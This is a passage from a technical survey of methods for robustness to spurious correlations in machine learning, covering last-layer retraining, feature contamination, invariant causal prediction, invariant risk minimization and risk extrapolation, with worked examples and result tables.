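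Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They trained it on Waterbirds by ERM, froze it, and discarded its last layer. They then assembled a small set of validation images with equal numbers from all four groups, so that the background no longer predicted the bird. They fitted a new last layer to the frozen network's activations for these images, as one fits a linear probe, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

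Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, in which the background is a useful cue. The same pattern appeared on three other benchmarks. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

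| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Mean, ERM | Mean, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO did about as well, with 91.4% on Waterbirds. It trains the entire network to reduce the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image.

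Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, without retraining the network, and worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained on data where the background always matched the bird, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The network's scores for an image were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so it makes mistakes where the background contributes more than the bird.

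The representation therefore encoded the bird in a form that a linear classifier could use, and the network did use it. But the last layer also gave a large weight to the background, whose relation to the label did not hold in the minority groups. Low worst-group accuracy is thus weak evidence that a network lacks the core feature.

Much of the worst-group accuracy that last-layer retraining achieves on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet pretraining, though. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network without first training its other layers on Waterbirds. Training those layers on Waterbirds beforehand improved worst-group accuracy by only 1.81 points.

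The result does not depend entirely on pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, and on versions with clothing or other digits in the lower half. The upper digit was the spurious feature. When it matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, networks with a retrained last layer could classify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When it matched every time, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining still worked well for clothing and digits, but not for cars and trucks, where the gap in complexity between the two halves is largest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks do respond to the photographs in this kind of data if one examines only the top-ranked components of the network.

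Changing the last layer was enough in the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained because core and spurious features sat in largely separate groups of neurons, and retraining reduced the weight of the spurious group. That group persisted after the network had learned the core feature if the spurious correlation was strong, but faded if the correlation was only about 60%.

The data used for last-layer retraining matter more than the procedure. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets. They found that retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. The apparent exceptions were methods that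 balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. Retraining therefore cannot identify the core feature unless someone supplies data, or a weighting of the data, in which the spurious correlation is weaker.

### Noisy and complex core features

Ye and colleagues show that a network can also learn too little of the core feature for retraining to recover it. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance η²_core. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η²_spu, and at test time only that noise is left. A wrongly labelled cow would be core noise, and a cow on sand would be spurious noise. The solution that minimizes training error gives the core feature a share

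α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. Suppose the spurious noise has three times the standard deviation of the core noise. Then α is 0.9. If the core noise is the larger by the same factor, α is 0.1.

In the simplest such network, with a single hidden unit, retraining can only rescale this mixture. Restoring the core signal to full strength multiplies everything by 1/α, which leaves the spurious noise with a weight of (1−α)/α, or 0.11 in the first case and 9 in the second. For wider two-layer linear networks, Ye and colleagues prove that if the core noise is smaller, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the best possible error. If the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the same ratio.

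"Freeze then Train" tested the effect of label noise by flipping some of the labels in Waterbirds. With 10% flipped, training on Waterbirds no longer improved on the ImageNet features. After the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was 87.6%, which is 5.5 points below the 93.1% reached by retraining a last layer on frozen ImageNet features. The paper's remedy, which freezes some pretrained features and trains the rest, reached 92.4%. Because frozen features alone did slightly better, the remedy seems to work on this benchmark mainly by protecting what the network had already learned from ImageNet.

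Texture is a less artificial example. When an object's shape conflicts with its texture, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies the image by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures. Training the entire network on such images gives 81.4%. Most of the preference for texture therefore seems to come from earlier layers.

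The relative complexity of the features also affects methods that try to find minority groups automatically. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples the network misclassifies break the spurious correlation, and trains again with more weight on them. This works if the network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. Qiu and colleagues constructed features of more similar difficulty, which networks learn at the same time. The examples the method selected overlapped poorly with the true minority group, and worst-group accuracy did not improve. They point out that popular benchmarks pair a very simple spurious feature with a much harder core feature, so success on them may not carry over. Difficulty can also vary between examples. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), even a small number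 of examples that combine a simple spurious feature with a complex core feature can make a network rely mainly on the spurious one.

### Feature contamination

Networks also learn features that do not predict the label at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Feature Contamination* while studying why robustness is hard to copy. Feature contamination is different from contaminated training data. Their teacher network was CLIP, a pretrained network whose accuracy holds up unusually well under distribution shift. A student with the same architecture but random initial weights learned to reproduce CLIP's representation of every training image. The researchers then fitted linear classifiers to both networks' representations and tested them on shifted data, repeating the experiment with six pretrained models and eight datasets.

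The students nearly matched their teachers in-distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones. They did even worse on two other datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any in the teacher's representation should hurt both teacher and student. A student can match the teacher's representation on the training images and still compute something different for other images, depending on which of the many possible solutions gradient descent finds.

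They analyse one such tendency of gradient descent in a two-layer network. An input with label y = ±1 has the form

x = y Σ_core z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j

where the m_j are perpendicular directions, one for each feature, and the z_j are independent random strengths between 0 and 1. The background strengths do not depend on y, so they tell the network nothing about the label. After the shift, they lie between −1 and 0, while the core features behave as before. The network computes Σ a_k ReLU(w_k·x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and zero otherwise.

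Suppose the label is cow or camel, and one background feature is brightness. Early in training, each neuron comes to respond to one class. Consider a neuron that responds to cows. An update from a cow picture adds some of that picture to the weights w_k, including its brightness. An update from a camel picture would subtract about the same amount of brightness, but the neuron is inactive for camels, and an inactive ReLU neuron receives no update. The update along a background direction m_j is proportional to

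E[(1{cow} − 1{camel}) · 1{w_k·x ≥ 0} · z_j]

where each 1{·} equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. Without the middle factor, the two classes would cancel. With it, only the cows count, and the weight on brightness grows even though cows and camels are equally bright.

The neuron now responds to shape plus brightness. If each has a weight of 1, a cow with shape strength 0.5 in a picture with brightness 0.5 produces an input of 1. In a dark picture with brightness −0.5, the same cow produces an input of 0, and the neuron no longer signals a cow. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network trained this way reaches almost zero error in-distribution but still has substantial error after the shift. This does not happen in linear networks, because they have no inactive neurons and the updates cancel.

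This mechanism limits what last-layer retraining can do. If core and spurious features occupy separate neurons, as Qiu and colleagues found, a new last layer can give the spurious ones less weight. But if one neuron adds shape and brightness together before the ReLU and the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and the shape information in that neuron is lost before the last layer.

It is uncertain how much of the failure in large networks comes from feature contamination. The proof covers a network with a fixed output layer, two classes of data, and a shift that reverses the sign of the background. The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Neurons in the student networks became more selective for particular classes during training, and that selectivity dropped on shifted data. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders to CIFAR-10 images independently of the label, visualizations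 of the learned features changed colour. They conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps by making networks represent background features more linearly, without removing them.

### Features that a single run misses

If gradient descent keeps only some of the useful features, different runs may keep different ones. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested this by training several networks on the same data with different random seeds and concatenating their representations. They say that a representation Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if a linear classifier on both together achieves a lower expected loss than one on Φ₂ alone. They prove that two ideal solutions of the training task never differ in this way on the training distribution, although they can on another distribution.

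The table compares networks trained on ImageNet, with linear probes fitted afterwards to two other tasks. iNaturalist 2018 is a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 93.9 million | 77.58% | 37.34% | 72.65% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained jointly | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
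| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |

The four separate runs scored less than a point higher than the wider network on ImageNet but more than nine points higher on iNaturalist. Since the jointly trained version has the same architecture, the number of features cannot explain the difference between the last two rows. In joint training, one of the four parts contributed nearly all of the performance on the training task, because the others had little left to add.

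Zhang and Bottou also found signs that a network can learn features during training and later lose them. On tasks with few examples, joining five snapshots from a single run worked about as well as joining five separate runs, and substantially better than the best single snapshot. Weight decay seems to contribute to this loss of features. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 probe on the same network fell from 49.7% to 29.2%. Choosing a network by its in-distribution accuracy can therefore mean choosing one with fewer features to use when the distribution shifts.

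Joining representations can also help under a natural shift. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital not in the training data, accuracy rose from 66.6% with one representation to 76.5% with twenty. A method that searches for different features reached 78.2% after only two rounds, so changing the seed is a rather inefficient way to get diverse features.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that the same loss affects pretraining on broad mixtures of data, even if the later task was part of the mixture. They call it an *information saturation bottleneck*. In their example, a network can learn two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest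 point. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "φ₁ is greater than one half" classifies the other three correctly, and a network biased towards using few features will not learn φ₂. Suppose a later task has half its examples at (0, 1) and a quarter at each of the two positive points. A linear classifier on φ₂ would be perfect, but one on φ₁ is right at most 75% of the time. The example depends on the classifier being linear, since the absolute value of φ₁ separates the classes perfectly.

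Yang and colleagues support the argument mostly by reinterpreting published results. They compare last-layer retraining with training directly on balanced data, using the stacked images with a 99% correlation. When the lower half showed clothing, retraining reached 94% and direct training 97%. When it showed cars and trucks, the figures were 81% and 90%. These gaps suggest that the networks had learned the core feature incompletely, even where a probe could find it. A comparison of genomic models is harder to interpret. Small supervised networks designed with a special workflow averaged 0.761 on a set of DNA tasks, against 0.725 for the best pretrained model. But two standard supervised networks scored 0.694 and 0.68, so the advantage may come from the workflow rather than from features that the pretrained models lack.

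## Invariance principles from causal inference to deep learning

Last-layer retraining removes a spurious feature only if it uses data in which that feature predicts the label less well, and getting such data usually requires knowing what the feature is. With invariance methods, the researcher instead sorts the data into environments, without having to know what differs between them, and searches for relations to the label that are the same in all of them. Statisticians first used this approach to find causes, and machine learning researchers later adapted it to learned representations.

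### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) for problems with a modest number of measured variables. Suppose a farmer wants to predict the growth of grass, Y, from the rainfall, X₁, and the milk yield of the cows that graze on it, X₂. Each number is a deviation from the average, and in suitable units

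Y = X₁ + noise of variance 10

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Rain affects the grass and the grass affects the milk, but the farmer doesn't know that and has only records from two regions. Rainfall has a variance of 10 in region A and 20 in region B, and nothing else differs.

ICP regresses Y on every subset of the predictors and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in both regions. With plenty of data, the farmer would find the following.

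| Predictors | Weights in A | Weights in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 30 | Fails |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Passes |
| Milk | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Fails |
| Rain and milk | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Passes |

Rain passes because a change in rainfall does not alter how grass responds to a given amount of rain. More generally, the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same as long as the differences between environments do not act on the target directly. Milk fails because regressing grass on milk means inferring a cause from its effect. The amount of grass that a given milk yield implies depends on how much grass there usually is, which changes with rainfall.

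Rain and milk together also pass, since the regions differ only in rainfall and the regression already includes rainfall. This subset would fail if there were a third region where disease made milk yields more erratic, because the weights would change. If the noise in X₂ had a variance of 4 there, they would be 0.29 and 0.71. With only two regions, the farmer has to rely on the last step of ICP, which keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passed, in this case only rain.

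If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, ICP's output includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, however many subsets are tested. This is because the set of direct causes is one of those subsets. It passes with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets contains only direct causes.

But ICP often finds too few causes. With a single environment there are no differences to test, so even the empty subset passes and ICP returns no causes. Peters and colleagues also construct a case in which two causes offset each other, so separate interventions on each leave the target's distribution unchanged and ICP finds neither. They prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian system if the data include a separate intervention on every variable other than the target and each intervention shifts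 its variable. In some systems a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

The guarantee depends on how the environments arise. If farmers in region B also used fertilizer, grass would respond differently to the same rain and the true cause could fail the test. An unmeasured influence on the grass can cause the same problem. The researcher also must not define the environments by the target or one of its effects, for instance by separating fields with high milk yields from those with low. Within these limits the environments can be almost anything. Peters and colleagues used gene-knockout experiments, with untouched cells as one environment and altered cells as the other. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. *Eliciting associations between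 clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) applies the procedure to correlations obtained by questioning language models, treating each patient population as an environment.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that with unlimited data and under two conditions on the environments, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing downstream of the target. The smallest such subset is the direct causes themselves. In the farm example, rain and milk pass together only because the two regions do not satisfy those conditions. Patel also found that two natural designs for the test were badly miscalibrated, and that even the best design rejected true hypotheses too often. This weakens the 95% guarantee, which assumes a valid test.

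Someone who wants predictions more than causes may not want the intersection. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes methods that choose the most predictive subset among those that pass, or average over several to reduce the effect of one mistaken test. On the farm data, the most predictive choice would be rain and milk, with an error variance of 0.91 instead of 10, but it would do worse than expected in the region with the diseased cows.

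Testing every subset becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a proof that solving for exact invariance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Photographs pose a more basic problem because an individual pixel is not a plausible cause of the label "cow". Deep learning methods therefore replace the subset of variables with a learned representation Φ(X).

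### Three things to hold constant

Researchers who learn a representation Φ have to decide which distribution should be the same in every environment. They have tried P(Φ), the distribution of the representation; P(Φ|Y), its distribution within each class; and P(Y|Φ), the distribution of the label given the representation. ICP uses the third, with a subset of the variables in place of Φ.

Matching P(Φ) is a common method in *domain adaptation*, where the researcher has labels for one environment and unlabelled data from another. It causes errors when the class proportions differ between the two. Suppose cows make up 50% of the animals in the first country and 90% in the second, and the network classifies the first country perfectly. If P(Φ) is the same in both, the network must also answer "cow" half the time in the second country, so it will be wrong on at least 40% of the animals there,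 even if a network that recognised the animals' shapes would make no mistakes in either country. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions and put the highest possible accuracy at 20%, but it is 60%.) *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) both prove that some such error is unavoidable, whatever the algorithm.

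Matching P(Φ|Y) avoids this problem, because it only requires the representation to have the same distribution among cows in both countries. But if a larger share of the cows in the second country are calves, a representation that distinguishes calves from adults will have a different distribution there, even though every calf is still correctly labelled "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues analyse the case of discrete inputs in which only P(X) changes and the labelling rule, including its noise, stays fixed. The raw input then supports an invariant predictor, but for almost every pair of environments, no useful representation has the same P(Φ|Y) in both.

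Matching P(Y|Φ) has its own weakness when Φ leaves some doubt about the label and the label proportions change. Suppose a shape detector responds to 75% of cows and 25% of camels in every country. In a country where half the animals are cows, an animal that triggers the detector has a 75% chance of being a cow. In a country where 90% are cows, the chance is 96%. P(Y|Φ) therefore differs between the two countries, even though the detector works the same way in both.

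Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that the right demand depends on what causes what. They consider an unobserved factor, such as lighting, that affects the input but not the label and whose correlation with the label varies between environments. Ideally, changing only the lighting would leave an input's representation unchanged. A representation with this property meets one of the three demands, but meeting that demand doesn't guarantee the property.

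One example is a network that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Both the disease and the lighting in the clinic affect the photograph. Because the disease is the label Y and helps cause the input, the ideal representation Φ has the same P(Φ|Y) in every clinic. Another example is predicting a disease from many medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its effects. Here the ideal representation retains only the causes, and P(Y|Φ) is the same in every hospital. In a third example, the task is to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people write differently and are also more likely to call a review helpful, and the strength of this link differs between products such as books and electronics. The ideal representation then has the same P(Φ) for all products, but the best classifier may differ between them. Enforcing an invariance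 that does not fit the problem can make a network depend *more* on the unstable factor.

Researchers disagree about the causal structure of ordinary image classification. Arjovsky and colleagues present it as mostly causal, because human annotators look at the pixels and then produce the label. If so, P(Y|X) should hardly change between environments, and ERM should do well with enough data and a large enough network. They contrast this with Bernhard Schölkopf's view that handwritten digits are effects of the digit the writer had in mind. The structure can also differ between datasets of the same kind. For example, if an X-ray is labeled with a biopsy result, the label does not come from the image.

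### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate invariant risk minimization (IRM) with an example like the farm, except that the noise in the target changes as well:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

In the two training environments, σ² is 10 and 20. Regressing Y on the cause X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, while regressing Y on the effect X₂ alone gives 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Regressing Y on both variables gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. The effect gets most of the weight because it differs from Y by noise of variance only 1, while the cause differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20.

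ERM on the pooled data gives X₁ a weight of 0.06 and X₂ a weight of 0.94. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the cause alone, so the training error gives no reason to reject it. But if the instrument that measures X₂ gets stuck at one million, the ERM predictor outputs about 940,000 whatever the true value of Y, while the regression on the cause works as well as before. If both X₁ and X₂ can take any value in new environments, the only linear rule with finite worst-case error gives the cause a weight of 1 and ignores the effect.

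Strict ICP would miss this rule. The residual variance after regressing on the cause is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the cause fails the test, as does every other subset of predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only an invariant predictor, meaning that the best classifier on top of Φ must stay the same across environments but the full distribution P(Y|Φ) may change.

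Let Rᵉ(f) be the average loss of a predictor f in environment e, and let w be a classifier that acts on the representation. IRM is the problem

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The constraint rules out representations for which the optimal classifier differs between environments. The objective then selects the most accurate of the remaining representations. The objective is needed because a representation that maps every input to zero can satisfy the constraint without predicting anything.

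*Against All Likelihood* (2026) interprets IRM as an instance of the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of science, in which laws are what remains invariant under transformations. It also applies the idea to contaminated text. If someone fills a language model's training data with the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", the repetition makes the sentence likely, but people recognise a true statement because it is invariant across channels of information.

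A predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint in the training environments may still fail in others. For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the invariance holds in all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 inputs, this means at least 200 environments at rank 1 and 53 at rank 50. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

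Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, allow nonlinear representations but require the distribution P(Y|Φ) to stay the same, as ICP does. They prove that the constrained problem yields the lowest possible worst-case error if three conditions hold. The training environments must together cover every value of the core features, Φ must have enough dimensions, and any representation that is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments. The last condition is the most demanding. It is close to what one would hope to prove, and Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody yet knows what would guarantee it in their general setting. It fails if a spurious correlation is equally strong in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to shortcuts in text classification,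 also states that the method depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The constraint contains a minimization problem for each environment, so solving IRM exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that a network can minimize by ordinary gradient descent. The derivation of this version, IRMv1, takes four steps.

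"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty D(w, Φ, e) that measures how far w is from the best classifier in environment e. The objective becomes Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)], where a larger λ gives invariance more weight.

The next step is to choose D. For a linear w and squared error, the best classifier is wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], so the squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖² looks like a natural choice. It behaves badly in the example above. Let Φ = (X₁, cX₂) and w = (1, 0), so that training should move c towards zero. If c is small but not zero, the best classifier makes up for it with a huge weight on the second entry. At σ² = 10 the distance is 1.7 for c = 1, about 83 for c = 0.1 and over 8,000 for c = 0.01, but exactly at c = 0 it drops to zero. Gradient descent would move away from the right answer. Multiplying through by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the inverse and gives

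D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is also zero only when w is the best classifier. In the example it equals c²σ⁴, or 100c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

The third step fixes w. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions the same but shrinks the vector inside D by the factor γ, so training could make the penalty vanish just by rescaling. Since a flexible Φ can absorb any rescaling or rotation of w, fixing w in advance does not limit which predictors can be represented, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in the linear case w can be set to the scalar 1. Φ(X) then becomes the output of the whole network, and w is a dummy multiplier on that output.

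Finally, they extend the penalty to other losses. For squared error, the expression inside D is half the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Using the gradient itself gives a penalty that also works for cross-entropy:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The penalty tests whether scaling all the network's outputs up or down could reduce the loss in an environment. In the example, the gradient for the pooled ERM predictor is 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so slightly smaller outputs would reduce the loss in the first and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM stops there, but their squares do not cancel. For the regression on the cause alone, both gradients are zero.

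One can also check every other linear predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂. Half the gradient in each environment is

σ²(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂²

If this is zero for two different values of σ², the expression in brackets and v₂² must both be zero, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ is 0 or 1. Two environments are therefore enough here to narrow the choice to the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero. The causal rule has half the error of the other.

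The penalty weight λ also has to be large enough. Summed over the two environments, the squared error is 30 for the cause alone and 1.9 for the pooled ERM predictor, whose squared gradients add up to 0.69. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the cause than for the ERM predictor only if λ is above about 41. Even with a suitable λ, the result of training can depend on the initial weights, because the penalty is not convex. For a nonlinear network, checking only the scale of the outputs is a much weaker test than the original constraint, so a predictor can pass it without being invariant.

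### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues made *Colored MNIST* from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They assigned each image a colour, red or green, based on the resulting label, then flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

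The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time at test. The label noise makes colour, the spurious feature, the better predictor during training, so a network that minimizes the pooled training error should follow colour even if it has learned the shapes perfectly. In the cow photographs, by contrast, the animal's shape is the better predictor in training too.

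| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

With ERM, the network mostly followed the colour. A rule that cannot tell the two training environments apart can reach at most 85% on new images from them, because colour is stronger evidence than shape whenever the two conflict. ERM's extra two points in training probably come from memorizing individual images. Compared with ERM, IRM was 17 points less accurate in training and 50 points more accurate at test. It came within about 6 points of the network that never saw the colours, although nobody specified during training that colour was the problem. The invariance was imperfect, since a network that ignored colour completely should be about equally accurate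 in all three environments, and the IRM network was 4 points less accurate at test than in training.

Either kind of invariance could explain the improvement on Colored MNIST. The two labels are equally common in every environment, and the mix of shapes within each label is the same across environments, so matching P(Φ|Y) could in principle have worked just as well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and Veitch separated the two kinds of invariance in a simplified version where each image is two bits, one for shape and one for colour. When they made the labels unequally common across four training environments, the IRM predictor's output again depended on colour for one of the two shapes. Reweighting the examples so that both labels were equally common in every environment fixed this.

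Wang and Veitch then generated the data in the opposite causal direction, with the shape determining the label and the frequency of the shapes varying between environments. Ordinary IRM found the right predictor, while the reweighted version output zero for every input. They add that researchers who use IRM routinely balance the labels, often without reporting it. These researchers may unknowingly be changing which relation the method treats as stable.

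### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, whereas a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. *Risk extrapolation* (REx) therefore favours predictors whose error is the same everywhere, even if that means a higher error. Its most practical form, V-REx, minimizes

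Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where the variance is taken over the m training environments.

The name comes from another version, MM-REx, which extends group DRO. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst environment, so it would choose the colour rule, whose worst error is 20%, over the shape rule, whose worst error is 25%. MM-REx also includes weighted sums of the errors in which some weights are negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour rule has an extrapolated error of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, the error it would have in an environment where colour was right only 70% of the time. The shape rule still has an error of 25%, so MM-REx chooses it.

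On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 68.7% for V-REx and 66.1% for MM-REx, against 22.3% for group DRO. They mark some of the scores in this comparison as tuned on the test set, which would make them optimistic. V-REx also did better than IRM on versions of the dataset in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour varied between training environments.

Equal errors are an unreliable sign of invariance, however, if the target is noisier in some environments than in others. In the example with σ² of 10 and 20, the regression on the cause has errors of 10 and 20, while the pooled ERM predictor, which relies almost entirely on the effect, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Both terms of V-REx are therefore lower for the ERM predictor. Krueger and colleagues found that REx performed poorly on tasks of this kind. IRM has the advantage on them because its penalty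 depends on whether the best predictor changes, not on the size of the remaining error.

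## When invariance training fails to find the invariant features

In the linear example with noise variances of 10 and 20, IRM needed only two environments to find the causal rule, because only one feature had an unstable relation to the target. A photograph of a cow contains many such features, including the ground, the sky and the season. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many environments IRM needs when several features are unstable. They also showed that IRM with a nonlinear network can fail unless the environments cover nearly every case the network will be used on.

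### How many environments a linear model needs

In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 and each input combines two kinds of features:

core features: z_c = yμ_c + noise of variance σ_c²

changing features: z_e = yμ_e + noise of variance σ_e²

The noise is Gaussian and independent across features. The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and linear representations, IRM finds the best predictor based on the core features alone if and only if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of changing features, d_e, barring coincidences such as two identical environments.

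Features that change between environments can still pass IRM's test when combined. Suppose two such features are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. Their means for cows are 2 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in the other. For camels, the means have the opposite sign. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has a mean of 3 for cows and a variance of 2 in both countries. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, which is what IRM tests for.

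In general, a weighted sum of the changing features with weights p passes if p·μ_e/σ_e² is the same in every environment. Each environment after the first adds one equation, and some nonzero combination satisfies them all as long as there are fewer equations than the d_e weights. In the example, a third country where the means for cows are 2 and −1 would leave no nonzero combination that passes.

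With too few environments, IRM selects the wrong predictor, because it picks the most accurate one that satisfies its invariance constraint. Suppose the measurement of the animal's shape has mean 1 for cows and variance 1. A classifier based on shape alone is right on 84% of the training pictures, and one based only on ground and sky is right on 98%. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint uses shape, ground and sky, and is right on 99%. In a country where the ground and sky correlations are reversed, it would be right on only 7%.

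If 50 of 100 inputs are core features, the threshold is 51 environments, close to the 53 that Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires. But Arjovsky and colleagues prove only that 53 are enough, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the method fails with fewer than 51. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more changing features than there are environments available.

### Nonlinear networks can imitate invariance

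For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but isn't. In the space of changing features, they place a ball around the mean for each class in each training environment. If an input falls inside any ball, the representation outputs only the core features. Otherwise, it outputs every feature, and the classifier weights them as ERM would.

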